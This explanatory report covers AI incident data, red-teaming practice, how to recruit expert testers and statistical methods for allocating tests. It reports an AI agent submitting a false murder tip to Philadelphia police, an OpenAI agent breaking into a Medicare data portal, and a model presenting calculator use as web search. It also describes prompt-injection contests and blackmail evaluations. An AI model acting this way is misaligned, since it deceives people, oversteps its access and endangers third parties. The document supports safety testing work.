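The records give only a crude picture by sector. In the AI Incident Database, *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* found that the deployers with the most incidents were Tesla, with 39, and Facebook, with 36. OpenAI had 20, and the self-driving taxi company Cruise had 12. No hospital, bank or benefits office made the top seven. But a ranking by company favours sectors with a few well-known companies, and a thousand hospitals with one incident each would not appear in it. The ranking also goes out of date quickly. By November 2026, *Whose Risks Count?* linked OpenAI to more incidents than any company in its sample of American-registered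 firms except Alphabet, Google's parent.

Harmed groups are even harder to identify. For *AI for All* (2024), researchers manually reviewed 551 incidents from the AI Incident Database and 575 from AIAAIC to find those involving diversity and inclusion. They needed a separate category for incidents whose records had too little information to decide. The database won't show that the person harmed was disabled or spoke little English if the newspaper report didn't mention it.

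Zero was the most informative count for tests, but it may be the least informative for incidents. An empty incident category can mean that a setting is safe, that nobody uses AI there, or that the people harmed never reached a journalist who writes in English. *From Incidents to Insights* makes the general point that incident data usually reflect what gets reported more than what happens. Still, a recorded incident proves that a failure is possible, and its details can show whether anyone had tested for it.

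### Three cases and the tests before them

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip about an unsolved murder through a form on a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had the model inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, and asked the police to get in touch. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police later found the tip marked as spam and that it never reached detectives.

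Anthropic had tested Claude Haiku 4.5 as an agent, and the model got a perfect score on the company's evaluation of agentic misalignment, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. But that evaluation tests for deliberate wrongdoing, such as blackmail, in a fictional workplace, so a perfect score is poor evidence of how a model will handle a witness form.

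The instructions had a similar gap. They barred Claude from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms, according to an Anthropic statement quoted in 102.5 The Bone's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). These rules addressed what could go wrong on a shopping site or in an email account, but none covered a police appeal for witnesses, which requires no account or payment. This was not the only such case. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists sensitive forms on real websites as one of four kinds of unintended action, all with minimal real-world impact so far.

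The Australian case involved an agent that OpenAI was using internally to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from emails and texts tabled in parliament. On 19 June, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, also said that at that stage no personal information was believed to have been accessed.

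This agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so test results for those models would not have applied to it. The timeline doesn't establish whether OpenAI had tested how this agent would react when a public body refused it data.

The two cases show that testing and research can themselves expose people who have never used the system. Neither case involved a customer, and neither is evidence that chatbots give bad advice about policing or health insurance.

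Character.AI, a companion service where users talk to invented characters, is closer to the neglected settings. In October 2024, a Florida mother sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who she said had become deeply attached to one of its characters. The company added protections for minors, and in November 2025 it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with characters. Steenstra and colleagues' simulated therapy sessions included a Character.AI therapist, but they took place after the boy's death and so don't show whether anyone had tested the service with lonely teenagers before then.

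### Can developers fix problems after release?

Some people argue that developers needn't test broadly because they can't test everything in advance. On this view, users will find the faults that matter after release, and developers can then fix them.

OpenAI's work on mental health is a good example of this approach. The company announced an update in October 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT's public release and after a family had alleged that it guided their teenage son to take his own life. OpenAI estimated that the update reduced responses falling short of its standards by 65% to 80%. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that the share of acceptable responses to a set of test prompts about suicide rose from 77% to 91%. A fix of that size helps many people, and OpenAI could draw on what real users had written, which no test team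 could have fully invented, but the fix came too late for anyone harmed before the update.

A developer learns about a harm through user reports only if somebody notices the harm, realises that the AI caused it, and tells someone who can pass it on to the developer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model gives 10,000 people broken computer code. If nine in ten notice, nine in ten of those blame the model, and one in twenty of those report it, the developer receives about 405 reports. If the model instead gives 10,000 people the wrong deadline for a benefits appeal, perhaps one in ten ever learns that the deadline was wrong, one in ten of those traces the error to the chatbot, and one in twenty of those reports it. The developer then receives five reports. A developer that fixed the most reported problems first would fix the code errors long before the deadline errors.

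Some people are especially unlikely to report harm. A man in a manic episode may think the chatbot that praised his business plan is the only one who understands him. A child may not know anything is wrong, and a woman whose partner reads her phone may not dare to complain. When a user dies, relatives have to find the conversation and work out what happened.

People who never used the system are in the weakest position to report an incident. If the Philadelphia tip had reached a detective, the police might have questioned a man because he fitted a description that an AI model had falsely claimed to recognise. He could hardly have reported an AI incident, since he would have had no way of knowing that one had occurred. Police officials didn't explain why the tip went to spam, so a similar tip might reach a detective.

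Developers can partly address this by searching their own records instead of waiting for complaints. Anthropic found the false tip this way, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review of billions of agent runs. This monitoring can catch a forbidden action or an explicit mention of suicide because both leave a recognisable trace. To catch a wrong deadline, however, the software would need a reliable way to determine the right one, and the chatbot could have used that to answer correctly.

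Searching records can also be slow.

| Stage | Philadelphia tip | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | 18 July | 19 June |
| Company knew of it | 28 September | By 12 August |
| Company told the agency | 7 October | 10 September |
| Total delay | 81 days | 83 days |

The Australian agency's staff then took almost 36 hours to see OpenAI's email, which had gone to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that OpenAI rated two further incidents "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months afterwards. All of these events happened on the companies' own systems, where they had full records and strong reason to check them. A benefits claimant with 30 days to appeal would have lost that right long before either company noticed.

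Fixing errors after release is reasonable for those that users spot quickly and can undo, such as a recipe with too much salt. It also helps with crises that leave clear signs in a conversation, provided the developer is looking for them. It doesn't justify skipping advance tests of advice on benefits, medication or immigration, where a few well-informed testers could catch mistakes that users would miss.

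## Ways of recruiting domain experts and what difference they make

AI companies seldom know the people who could catch the mistakes that users miss. A welfare adviser or a midwife is unlikely to have contacts at OpenAI, and OpenAI is unlikely to know which ones would make good testers. Companies, universities and charities have tried several ways of connecting these experts with AI companies, which differ in whom they reach, what they pay and which version of a system people can test.

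### OpenAI's standing network

In September 2023, OpenAI invited outside experts to join a standing group of testers called the Red Teaming Network. It listed 26 fields, including healthcare, law, finance, education, child safety and languages. The list, which was not meant to be complete, did not include housing, immigration, social work or farming. Applicants had to have expertise in a relevant field and no conflicts of interest, but didn't need technical skills or experience with AI. OpenAI also looked for people from varied places and backgrounds who spoke more than one language. Applications closed that December.

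Joining OpenAI's red-teaming network does not guarantee any work. OpenAI picks members for each project, and some might test for only five to ten hours in a year. It pays them for that time, and they work under a non-disclosure agreement.

According to Ahmad and colleagues, once OpenAI has chosen what to test, its staff put together a group of testers whose professions, education, ages, genders, locations and languages suit the questions they want to answer. They give the testers instructions and access to the model through the ordinary product, a programmatic interface for running many tests, or a platform that shows several answers side by side. Testers record each prompt and response, the kind of harm, how serious it is and why they think so. Staff then decide whether an existing policy covers each finding and, if none does, whether to write one.

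Testers can get the model at four stages.

| Version | What it is good for | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Before release, without safeguards | Finding out early what the model is able to do | Harder to use, and unlike the product the public will get |
| Before release, with some safeguards | Checking whether the model itself refuses dangerous requests | Still unlike the final product |
| Before release, with safeguards in the model and the system around it | Checking those outer safeguards too | May lack the monitoring and enforcement of the live product |
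| After release | Testing the whole product as people use it | People are already exposed to any faults |

A virologist may need access to the first version, but a welfare adviser can test the released product, which anyone can use. The adviser mostly needs pay, time and somebody who will act on the findings.

Neither the call nor the paper gives the number of members in each field, so it isn't clear whether the lawyers and health workers who joined were given much to do.

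OpenAI also consults experts outside red teaming, a term it reserves for stress-testing particular safeguards. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how biology specialists tried their own scenarios from start to finish on versions of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 that would answer any request. In a survey, they scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice.

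This survey method could work well for a pharmacist or debt adviser, who could bring a realistic case from work, follow it through and score the answers for what they leave out. OpenAI's published example covers only biology.

### Microsoft's gifts to universities

Microsoft announced its External Red Team Alliance in July 2026. According to Siva Kumar, the first part consists of gifts to 18 university labs on six continents. The second is a network of specialists who can join Microsoft's own red team when it lacks knowledge of a language, culture, type of attack or technical field.

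At least two of the labs, one at the University of Washington (Pistorius, 2026) and NYU's Alignment Research Group (NYU, 2026), received $25,000 each. If the other 16 received the same amount, Microsoft gave $450,000 in total. A lab could use $25,000 to pay a nurse $50 an hour for 500 hours of testing, but the gifts are unrestricted, so the lab doesn't have to do any red teaming. The Washington lab studies digital safety and technology's role in relationships, while the NYU group works on longer-term concerns about highly capable models.

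Unrestricted funding lets researchers pursue subjects that Microsoft has no commercial reason to study, but it also means Microsoft can't steer them towards neglected ones. Microsoft could do that more directly through the specialist network, although it has not announced the network's size, pay or any results.

### Prize contests

Gray Swan, one of the outside testers of GPT-6 Astra, runs an online Arena where people compete to make AI models break their rules. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored its autumn 2026 competition, which offered $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Contestants used prompt injection (hidden instructions) to try to hijack AI agents with safeguards in simulated environments. Gray Swan also runs private contests, sometimes on models without safeguards, for vetted people who have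 signed NDAs.

If all of the roughly 15,000 members of the Arena's online community had entered, the prizes would have averaged $20 per person. Contests are therefore a cheap way to get many people to try, but they are poorly suited to paying a professional for a week's work. They also reward only successful attacks, so a nurse who spent a weekend establishing that a chatbot's advice was sound would earn nothing.

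The best performer at tricking models in the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. This is encouraging for anyone recruiting outside the technology industry, though it doesn't show that the contest tested legal advice. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people can now do this work because attacking an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. The relaunched Arena has beginners' challenges and training certificates, and top performers can be invited to work on real testing projects.

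Contests need a clear way to decide who has won. Organisers can easily check whether an agent sent money to the wrong account, but they would need a doctor to judge whether an answer about seizure medication left out something vital, and two doctors might disagree.

### Public exercises and community events

Kennedy and colleagues argue that governments can recruit testers from the whole population. Their 2025 paper covers three exercises, including the Singapore challenge and an online event that 457 Americans joined in 2024. The 30 highest scorers in the American event formed the pool for an in-person exercise that October at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and security. Two teams tested office software from four companies for six kinds of harm and judged how useful a NIST list of AI risks was as a guide.

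The paper concludes that public exercises produce meaningful results, that they can help smaller companies with no red team, and that most countries developing AI could run them. It does not report the number of failures found in the American exercises or compare the exercises with a professional team. Some of its authors work for Humane Intelligence, which organised the events, so the conclusion rests largely on the organisers' judgement.

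Anyone could enter the online round, but choosing the top scorers for the second round favoured people who were good at making models misbehave. A dietitian who knew a lot about food allergies but little about prompting could easily have missed it.

Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues studied public red-teaming events through 26 interviews and observation at three of them. The research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance published their report, *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*. Some questions at these events were about places that a professional tester might never have thought to ask about. At DEF CON, a hacker conference, a community college student from a small town in India asked a model about her home town and got only generalities. At an event in Greenwood, a historically Black district of Tulsa, a model failed on questions about the oral history of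 Oscarville, a Black community in Georgia that now lies under a reservoir.

The people at these events could choose their questions, but they were testing systems that companies had already built. In the Singapore challenge, the specialists also helped decide which prejudices to look for. A project led by an affected community would give participants more control. A group of disabled people, for example, might choose which product to test and which harms to look for, keep the records and decide what to publish, though they would still need the company to fix whatever they found.

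### What prompting leaves out

Singh and colleagues consider prompting a model valuable but criticise companies for treating it as the whole of red teaming. Military and security red teams also look for problems in the organisation itself, because many failures come from people's routine habits. Researchers have partly attributed the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger to such habits. One interviewee wanted an AI red team to ask who built the model, what it would connect to and what safeguards surrounded it.

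Suppose a council's chatbot gives tenants last year's deadline for challenging a rent increase. A tester can find the error by prompting the chatbot, but to learn the cause, someone has to ask who updates its documents. They may find that the person responsible has left and nobody took over the work. If the council has also closed its telephone line, the error does more damage because tenants have no easy way to check the answer.

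A developer told Singh and colleagues that the people who know how to reduce harm work far from the point of use, while those with the power to reduce it are much closer to the user. Contract red-teamers also said that companies rarely told them what had changed because of their findings. Most of the interviews date from 2023, and practices may have improved since. The criticisms still support hiring people who know both how an office works and what its chatbot should answer.

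### Who attacks and who judges

The best evidence on whether the choice of tester matters comes from *STAR*, a study by researchers at Google (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024). In it, 225 people held 8,360 conversations with a proprietary model. Software generated an assignment for each conversation, specifying which rule the tester should try to make the model break, how hard to push, and a use of the model, such as searching for information. Testers chose their own topic. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the assignment also named a group, such as Black women, for the model to target.

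Two other people then rated each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their ratings. Medical professionals rated the medical conversations, and fact-checkers rated those about public affairs. When the two ratings were at least two points apart, a third person read both explanations and added a rating.

To see what the assignments achieved, Weidinger and colleagues used software to sort conversations into 20 subjects. They compared their own exercise with an earlier one by Anthropic, the DEF CON event, and real conversations in which users had flagged a problem. The percentages below come from their counts, with some similar subjects combined.

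| Subject | *STAR* | Anthropic | DEF CON | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and race bias | 41.7% | 5.7% | 3.2% | 3.8% |
| Medicine and wellness | 14.2% | 3.7% | 3.8% | 3.9% |
| Crime and other malicious use | 4.1% | 36.1% | 8.0% | 2.1% |
| Advice and recommendations | 1.3% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 30.1% |

The assignments led testers to concentrate on the subjects the researchers had chosen. Medicine got nearly four times the share it had in the other two exercises. Testers in those exercises had more open-ended instructions but did not spread evenly across subjects, and Anthropic's testers spent much of their time on crime.

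None of the three exercises focused much on advice and recommendations, the subject of 30.1% of the conversations that users flagged. This gap is striking, but the sorting of conversations is rough and can reflect their style as well as their subject. The figure also doesn't measure serious harm, because users may flag a disappointing restaurant tip as readily as a dangerous dose.

Weidinger and colleagues also tested whether belonging to the targeted group affected raters' judgments. Raters from the group judged that the model had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of conversations, compared with 41% for other raters. For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Group members were more likely to object to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes.

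The combined figures are less reliable. For raters outside the group, the paper gives 30% in the text and 39% in a table. A combined rate should fall between the rates for the separate rules, but both figures are below the 41% that the table gives for each rule. The result for hate speech is the safest to use.

In this study, lived knowledge helped testers from the targeted group recognise harm, but it made no measurable difference to how well they could get the model to break the rules. An organiser with only a few hours of an expert's time might do best to spend them on judging answers. The experiment was in English and covered only gender and race, so it can't show whether nurses would be better than laypeople at provoking medical errors. They might be, since they may well know which missing details are likely to confuse a chatbot.

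### How instructions change the result

An expert can also miss a problem because of how the organisers describe the task. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found instructions ranging from one sentence to more than 500 words. Some left testers to decide what counted as harm, while others defined it category by category.

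The researchers took instructions from five real exercises with human testers and had an AI model rewrite them. Each new version named one of three kinds of harm (physical harm, psychological harm or harm to people's autonomy) at one of three levels of detail, which produced 45 sets of instructions. An attacking model followed each set against five target models, for 22,500 attempts, and another model judged the 20,812 usable results.

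| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Broad description of the harm | 18.3% |
| Moderately specific description | 16.1% |
| Very specific description | 17.3% |
| With examples | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm | 15.1% |
| Without a definition of harm | 18.7% |

Short and long instructions also did better than medium ones. On average, changing the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, almost as much as changing the target model (about 1.31). A team that reports few failures may therefore have a safe model or unhelpful instructions.

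No people took part in these simulations, and they could respond quite differently from models. For instance, a definition of harm might make an attacking model more cautious but help a social worker understand the task. The effects of examples and definitions are also uncertain. Some of the five original texts included them and others didn't, but another difference between the texts could explain the results.

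A high success rate doesn't mean broad coverage either, because someone who copies a good example a hundred times may get a hundred failures of the same kind. One of Singh and colleagues' interviewees had noticed that testers with a list of known harms tended to fall back on it, even when organisers encouraged them to look further. In *STAR*, organisers assigned the area and testers picked the topic, which is a sensible compromise. For example, an organiser could assign "appeals against refused benefits" to a welfare adviser and let the adviser choose the cases.

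### Obstacles, and what organisers have tried

Confidentiality can stop experts from reporting problems even to the company. Some red-teamers told Singh and colleagues that they had not reported a safety issue because raising it under an NDA might prevent them from discussing it publicly later. OpenAI has tried to make its terms clearer by publishing extracts from its contracts. Outside testers may use their work in non-commercial research if OpenAI approves it first, but the outputs of unreleased models count as confidential. One extract makes an exception for academic results from a version that is already public, and ends most confidentiality after two years. A benefits expert could use that exception by repeating a test on the released product.

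In the United States, a company can suspend the accounts of people who test its models without a contract, or sue them for breaking its terms of service, even if they acted in good faith. Feffer and colleagues asked several companies for permission to test their closed models and got no reply, so they left those models out and relied mainly on models whose licences allow such testing. Choosing models this way protects researchers but makes them less likely to test products that the public may use more.

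Researchers have proposed a "safe harbour", a promise that companies won't punish good-faith testing. Singh and colleagues also recommend a practice from computer security in which testers tell a company about a serious flaw and give it time to fix it before they publish. This reduces the danger to the public, but doesn't protect the tester from a lawsuit unless the company agrees. For a small charity, a contract or an organised exercise with clear permission is much safer.

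The time before a release is often too short to recruit experts carefully. Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra, and few organisers could find and brief a group of immigration advisers in that time. A standing network helps because its members have already applied and agreed to the terms. Singh and colleagues point out that community exercises are easier to arrange after release. One of their interviewees wanted an attempt to imagine harms before release, followed by research with real users.

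Distress is another obstacle. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue that red teaming differs from content moderation because testers have to help create the harmful material. To find out whether a model will write racist propaganda, for example, a tester may have to think and write like a white supremacist. Red-teamers in earlier studies and press reports described guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of post-traumatic stress.

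Red-teamers may feel distress even when they know the other party is a machine. In a virtual version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, participants gave electric shocks to a simulated learner. They showed physical signs of stress even when the learner communicated only by text, though less than when they could see and hear her. Pendse and colleagues also cite a survey of 188 content moderators in which 93.1% had moderate to severe distress. They give no comparable figure for red-teamers, and those in an Anthropic study felt positive about their work, so the risk probably varies widely with the task.

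Managers can divide distressing work unequally. A red-teamer interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) described a workplace where managers gradually gave all the testing of AI pornography to women, after deciding it could affect men's health. Red-teamers in the study also said their organisations didn't acknowledge the psychological strain of the work.

Organisers can reduce the harm in several ways. Weidinger and colleagues built in time for rest and let people opt out of tasks. Ahmad and colleagues recommend informed consent, fair pay and mental health support, and warn that marginalised people may face greater harm. Pendse and colleagues suggest borrowing protective practices from actors, therapists, conflict photographers and moderators. Automation reduces exposure but doesn't end it. Feffer and colleagues still had to read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm that their software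 had produced.

This matters especially for neglected users. A survivor of domestic abuse may spot at once that a chatbot's safety advice would alert a violent partner, but reading such answers all day could be painful. An organiser might ask the survivor to help design the test cases and have a trained support worker review most of the answers.

Low pay affects quality as well as fairness. Anthropic found that some crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for money, reused a simple template and changed a few words to finish more tasks. Weidinger and colleagues instead paid testers for their time, at a local living wage, which removed the reason to rush. An interviewee in Singh and colleagues' study suggested that governments and foundations share the cost, so that testers would not depend on the developer for their income.

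An expert may know a subject thoroughly and still be a poor tester. An AI governance specialist complained to Singh and colleagues that companies were using people with no training in red teaming. A participant at the Greenwood event thought most people there were beginners and compared the event to feeding caviar to a baby. One remedy is training in stages, which Gray Swan now offers.

Another approach is to pair the expert with a technical tester. A welfare adviser could explain that claimants often confuse income before and after tax, and the tester could turn this into 40 conversations that vary the wording, the state and the order of the facts. The adviser would then judge the answers. This would take two people's time. The Stanford-led medical exercise similarly brought clinicians and technical professionals together, but neither it nor *STAR* compared pairs with experts working alone,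 so the benefit is plausible but unmeasured.

### Matching routes to settings

These matches are judgements based on whom each route reaches and what it lets them do.

| Route | Neglected setting it suits | Main weakness there |
|---|---|---|
| Standing network | Medical, legal or financial advice that needs qualified testers before a release | The developer chooses the fields and the testers |
| Expert probing by survey | Long, realistic cases in which a missing fact does the harm, such as advice on medication | Experts may disagree, and OpenAI's published example covers only biology |
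| Gifts to universities | Languages and regions where researchers first have to find out what can go wrong | Recipients may choose another subject |
| Prize contests | AI agents that handle payments or private records, where organisers can verify a failure | Subtle errors are hard to score, and most entrants earn little |
| Public exercises | Widely used products and local prejudices, especially after release | Participants may lack specialist knowledge or time |
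| Work led by affected communities | Disabled people, abuse survivors and others whose risks outsiders may not recognise | Testing can cause distress, and the group can't make the company act |
| Expert paired with a technical tester | Benefits, housing and immigration advice, where experts rarely have testing experience | Each test takes two people's time |

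## Methods for deciding where the next tests should go

An organiser who has recruited a pharmacist, a welfare adviser and a midwife still has to decide how many hours each should spend on testing. That depends on whether the organiser wants to estimate how often a model fails in known ways, such as recommending a wrong dose, or to find kinds of failure that nobody has listed. A plan that suits one goal can suit the other badly, because asking 500 similar questions gives a precise failure rate but teaches a tester almost nothing new after the first few failures.

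### Dividing tests among known settings

To estimate failure rates, statisticians use stratified sampling. They divide conversations into groups, test a random sample from each, and combine the results according to each group's share of use. The most precise overall estimate comes from making the number of tests in each group proportional to:

share of use × standard deviation of failure ÷ √(cost per test)

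Without the cost term, this is Neyman allocation, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934. The standard deviation measures how much results vary from one test to the next. For a pass-or-fail test with failure rate p, it is √(p(1 − p)), which is zero if the model always passes or always fails and highest if it fails half the time. A group with more varied results needs more tests because a small sample from it is more likely to give an inaccurate estimate.

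Suppose an organiser can afford 1,000 tests, all at the same cost, and guesses the failure rates in the table. All the numbers are invented.

| Group | Share of use | Guessed failure rate | Tests | Severity weight | Tests after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 90% | 1% | 791 | 1 | 131 |
| Benefits | 9% | 5% | 173 | 10 | 286 |
| Medication | 1% | 20% | 35 | 100 | 583 |

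Medication answers fail 20 times as often as everyday ones but get only 35 tests, because they hardly affect the overall failure rate. That is too few to estimate the medication failure rate well. If seven of the 35 answers were wrong, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 36%.

An organiser who wants to estimate total harm instead of the number of failures can multiply each group's share by a severity weight. With weights of 1, 10 and 100, medication gets 583 tests instead of 35. The model, its users and the guessed failure rates stay the same, so the increase comes only from the organiser's judgement that one medication error is as bad as 100 everyday ones.

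That judgement affects the allocation more than the guessed failure rate does. If the organiser lowers the medication weight from 100 to 10, medication gets 123 tests. If the weight stays at 100 and the guessed failure rate drops from 20% to 2%, medication still gets 329. Testing can also correct a bad guess about a failure rate, but it can't determine how many spoiled dinners are as bad as one overdose.

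An extreme severity weight can give one category most of the tests. Suppose the organiser adds a category for weapons requests, which make up one conversation in a million, and assigns it a guessed failure rate of 1% and a severity weight of 100 million. The formula would give that category about 94% of the tests. A developer would do better to set a separate budget for catastrophic risks and use the formula for everything else.

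Now suppose each medication test costs 25 times as much as the others because it needs a pharmacist. The formula then divides the medication figure by five, the square root of 25. The shares of tests become about 24% for everyday questions, 54% for benefits and 22% for medication, but medication still takes about 88% of the money. A budget that could pay for 1,000 of the cheaper tests would pay for about 160 tests in this mix, 35 of them on medication.

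Organisers need realistic cost figures for this calculation, but few have been published. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) found that none of the red-teaming case studies it reviewed reported complete costs.

They also need standard deviations, which they can't know before testing. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, estimate them by having a smaller, cheaper model answer each question ten times. They group the questions by how much the smaller model's answers vary, then use its consistency within each group to decide how many of the larger model's answers to check. On exam-style benchmarks with known answers, this saved an average of 22.9% of the checking budget compared with choosing questions at random. No developer seems to have published results from using Neyman allocation to divide red teaming among domains.

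The formula also assumes that the tests in each group are typical of real conversations, which red-team tests are not. Failure rates from red teaming can still help an organiser compare settings.

### What a clean result rules out

If n independent tests find no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The rule holds because the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ when the true failure rate is p, and that chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. The failure rate could therefore be as high as about 1% after 300 clean tests, and about 9% after 35 clean medication tests.

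Gaikwad's laptop experiment found no failures in English on 50 standard requests and 25 "contextual" ones. The rule of three gives upper limits of 6% and 12% for the failure rates. Gaikwad used a slightly more cautious method and got 7.1% and 13.3%.

The rule works only if the tests are independent. If a tester rewords one question 50 times, the organiser may learn little more than from a single test. The limit also applies only to questions like the ones tested.

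OpenAI can use far larger samples. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply from each and had an unreleased model write a new one. Another model then checked the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers chose conversations uniformly at random, so each subject's share of the tests matched its share of use.

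Simulating deployment worked fairly well for failures that became noticeably more or less common between models, correctly predicting the direction of the change 84% of the time. Its worst error for GPT-5.4 was on how often the model used the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, which was 21 times as common as predicted. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) states that the company has already used the method to inform release decisions.

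Even a sample of about 700,000 conversations is too small to detect rare failures reliably. If the sample contains no failures, the rule of three implies that the true rate could still be as high as about one in 233,000. But Williams and colleagues assumed that a new kind of failure would have to appear at least ten times for their audit to be sure of noticing it. That raises the lowest rate the audit could reliably detect to about 0.003%, or one in 35,000. In a billion replies, a failure at that rate would occur more than 28,000 times.

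The method is weaker still for uncommon subjects. A subject that comes up in one conversation in 10,000 would account for only about 70 of the 700,000. Even if all 70 answers were sound, the failure rate for that subject could be as high as 4%. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could oversample conversations likely to go wrong and then correct for the oversampling, a form of stratified sampling.

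The sample also excludes business accounts, conversations with file attachments, and traffic from products that other companies build on OpenAI's models. The researchers therefore couldn't test what happens when a claimant uploads a letter refusing a benefit, or when a patient uses a hospital's own chatbot.

Outsiders can do something similar with WildChat, a public collection of shared chats. Predictions from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions from OpenAI's private data. The WildChat predictions could be accurate enough for a university to choose which subjects to test more closely.

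### Estimating how much remains undiscovered

An organiser can use the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, to judge whether more testing is likely to reveal new kinds of failure. The organiser divides the number of kinds found exactly once by the total number of findings. If 30 of 200 findings are the only example of their kind, the next finding has about a 15% chance of being a new kind.

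The reason is that 30 of the 200 findings are the only ones of their kind, so each would have been new if it had come last. The next finding should have about a 30 in 200 chance of being new, provided it comes from the same process.

The estimate can be rough. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a formula for the margin of error that holds for any mix of kinds. For 200 findings, the guaranteed 95% margin is about 36 percentage points either way, so the true figure behind the 15% estimate could in principle be anything up to 51%. Errors will usually be much smaller, but 200 findings are still too few to reliably tell 12% from 15%.

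A team that re-estimates the chance of a new failure after every test, and stops as soon as the estimate looks low, may have stopped during a lucky run. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) developed an upper limit on this chance that stays valid however often the team checks it. The team chooses an acceptable chance of a new failure and stops testing when the limit falls below it.

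They tried this on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which an AI model had identified 538 kinds of failure. The chance that the next session would contain a new kind started at about 15% and slowly fell below 10%. Their method needed 3,045 sessions on average to show with confidence that the chance was below 10%. Every failure is new at the start, so about 15% of sessions must have contained a failure. So when the chance of a new kind had fallen to 10%, the testers still hadn't seen the kinds that about two-thirds of failures belonged to.

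That depends on how finely the team sorts its findings. A team that counts every wrong deadline as the same kind of failure will soon stop finding new kinds, while one that separates deadlines by benefit and by state may go on finding them for months. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows how large the effect can be with a related measure, the share of cases in categories with fewer than five examples. That share was about 95% in data on 275 hospital admissions sorted by detailed diagnosis code. The paper also defines a version that gives more weight to categories where mistakes do more harm. Li and colleagues' method ignores severity, so it counts a fatal failure and a trivial one equally.

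If all the testers share a background, the Good–Turing estimate can make coverage look much more complete than it is. Suppose ten English-speaking security engineers produce 200 findings, and four are the only example of their kind. The estimated chance that the next finding will be of a new kind is 2%, so an eleventh engineer would probably find little that was new. But a Yoruba-speaking carer or a welfare adviser might find something new on the first attempt.

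Weidinger and colleagues warn that red-teamers tend to drift towards weaknesses that are familiar or easy to exploit, and that their attacks reflect their own experience. Majumdar and colleagues report that most red-teamers employed by companies have limited knowledge of languages, cultures, history, law or ethics.

Capture–recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals, has the same weakness. Suppose one team finds 50 kinds of failure and another finds 40, with 20 in common. The first team found half of the second team's 40, so its own 50 are probably about half of the total, which would be 100. Together the teams have found 70, leaving about 30. If the teams think alike and have 32 kinds in common, the same calculation gives a total of about 63, of which they have found 58, so they appear almost finished. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) applies this method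 to incomplete records of what AI agents did.

An organiser can check for this problem by keeping separate lists of findings for testers with different backgrounds. If 60% of the midwives' findings are missing from the engineers' list, the engineers' low Good–Turing estimate was falsely reassuring.

### Moving tests as results arrive

Organisers don't have to fix the whole plan in advance. With adaptive allocation, each result helps decide where the next test goes.

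Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, tried this with an AI agent for airline bookings. They gave each of 70 scenarios an impact score. Scenarios with irreversible actions scored 5, other changes scored 3 or 4, and requests for information scored 1. The program then repeats three steps:

1. For each scenario, it picks a failure rate at random from those that fit the results so far. A scenario with few results has a wide range, so it sometimes gets a high number and another chance.
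2. It multiplies this rate by the impact score and runs the scenario with the highest result.
3. It records whether the agent failed and updates the range for that scenario.

The full version also learns which features of a scenario, such as a payment, tend to occur with failure. This helps most at the beginning, when the program has no results for most scenarios.

The researchers replayed 824 recorded trials, adding each failure's impact score to a running total. With 50 trials, the full method reached 86% of the highest possible total, compared with 25% for an even split, which used about a third of its trials on scenarios that never failed. The advantage shrank with more trials, but after 700 the even split had still reached only 81%, while the adaptive methods had reached almost 100%.

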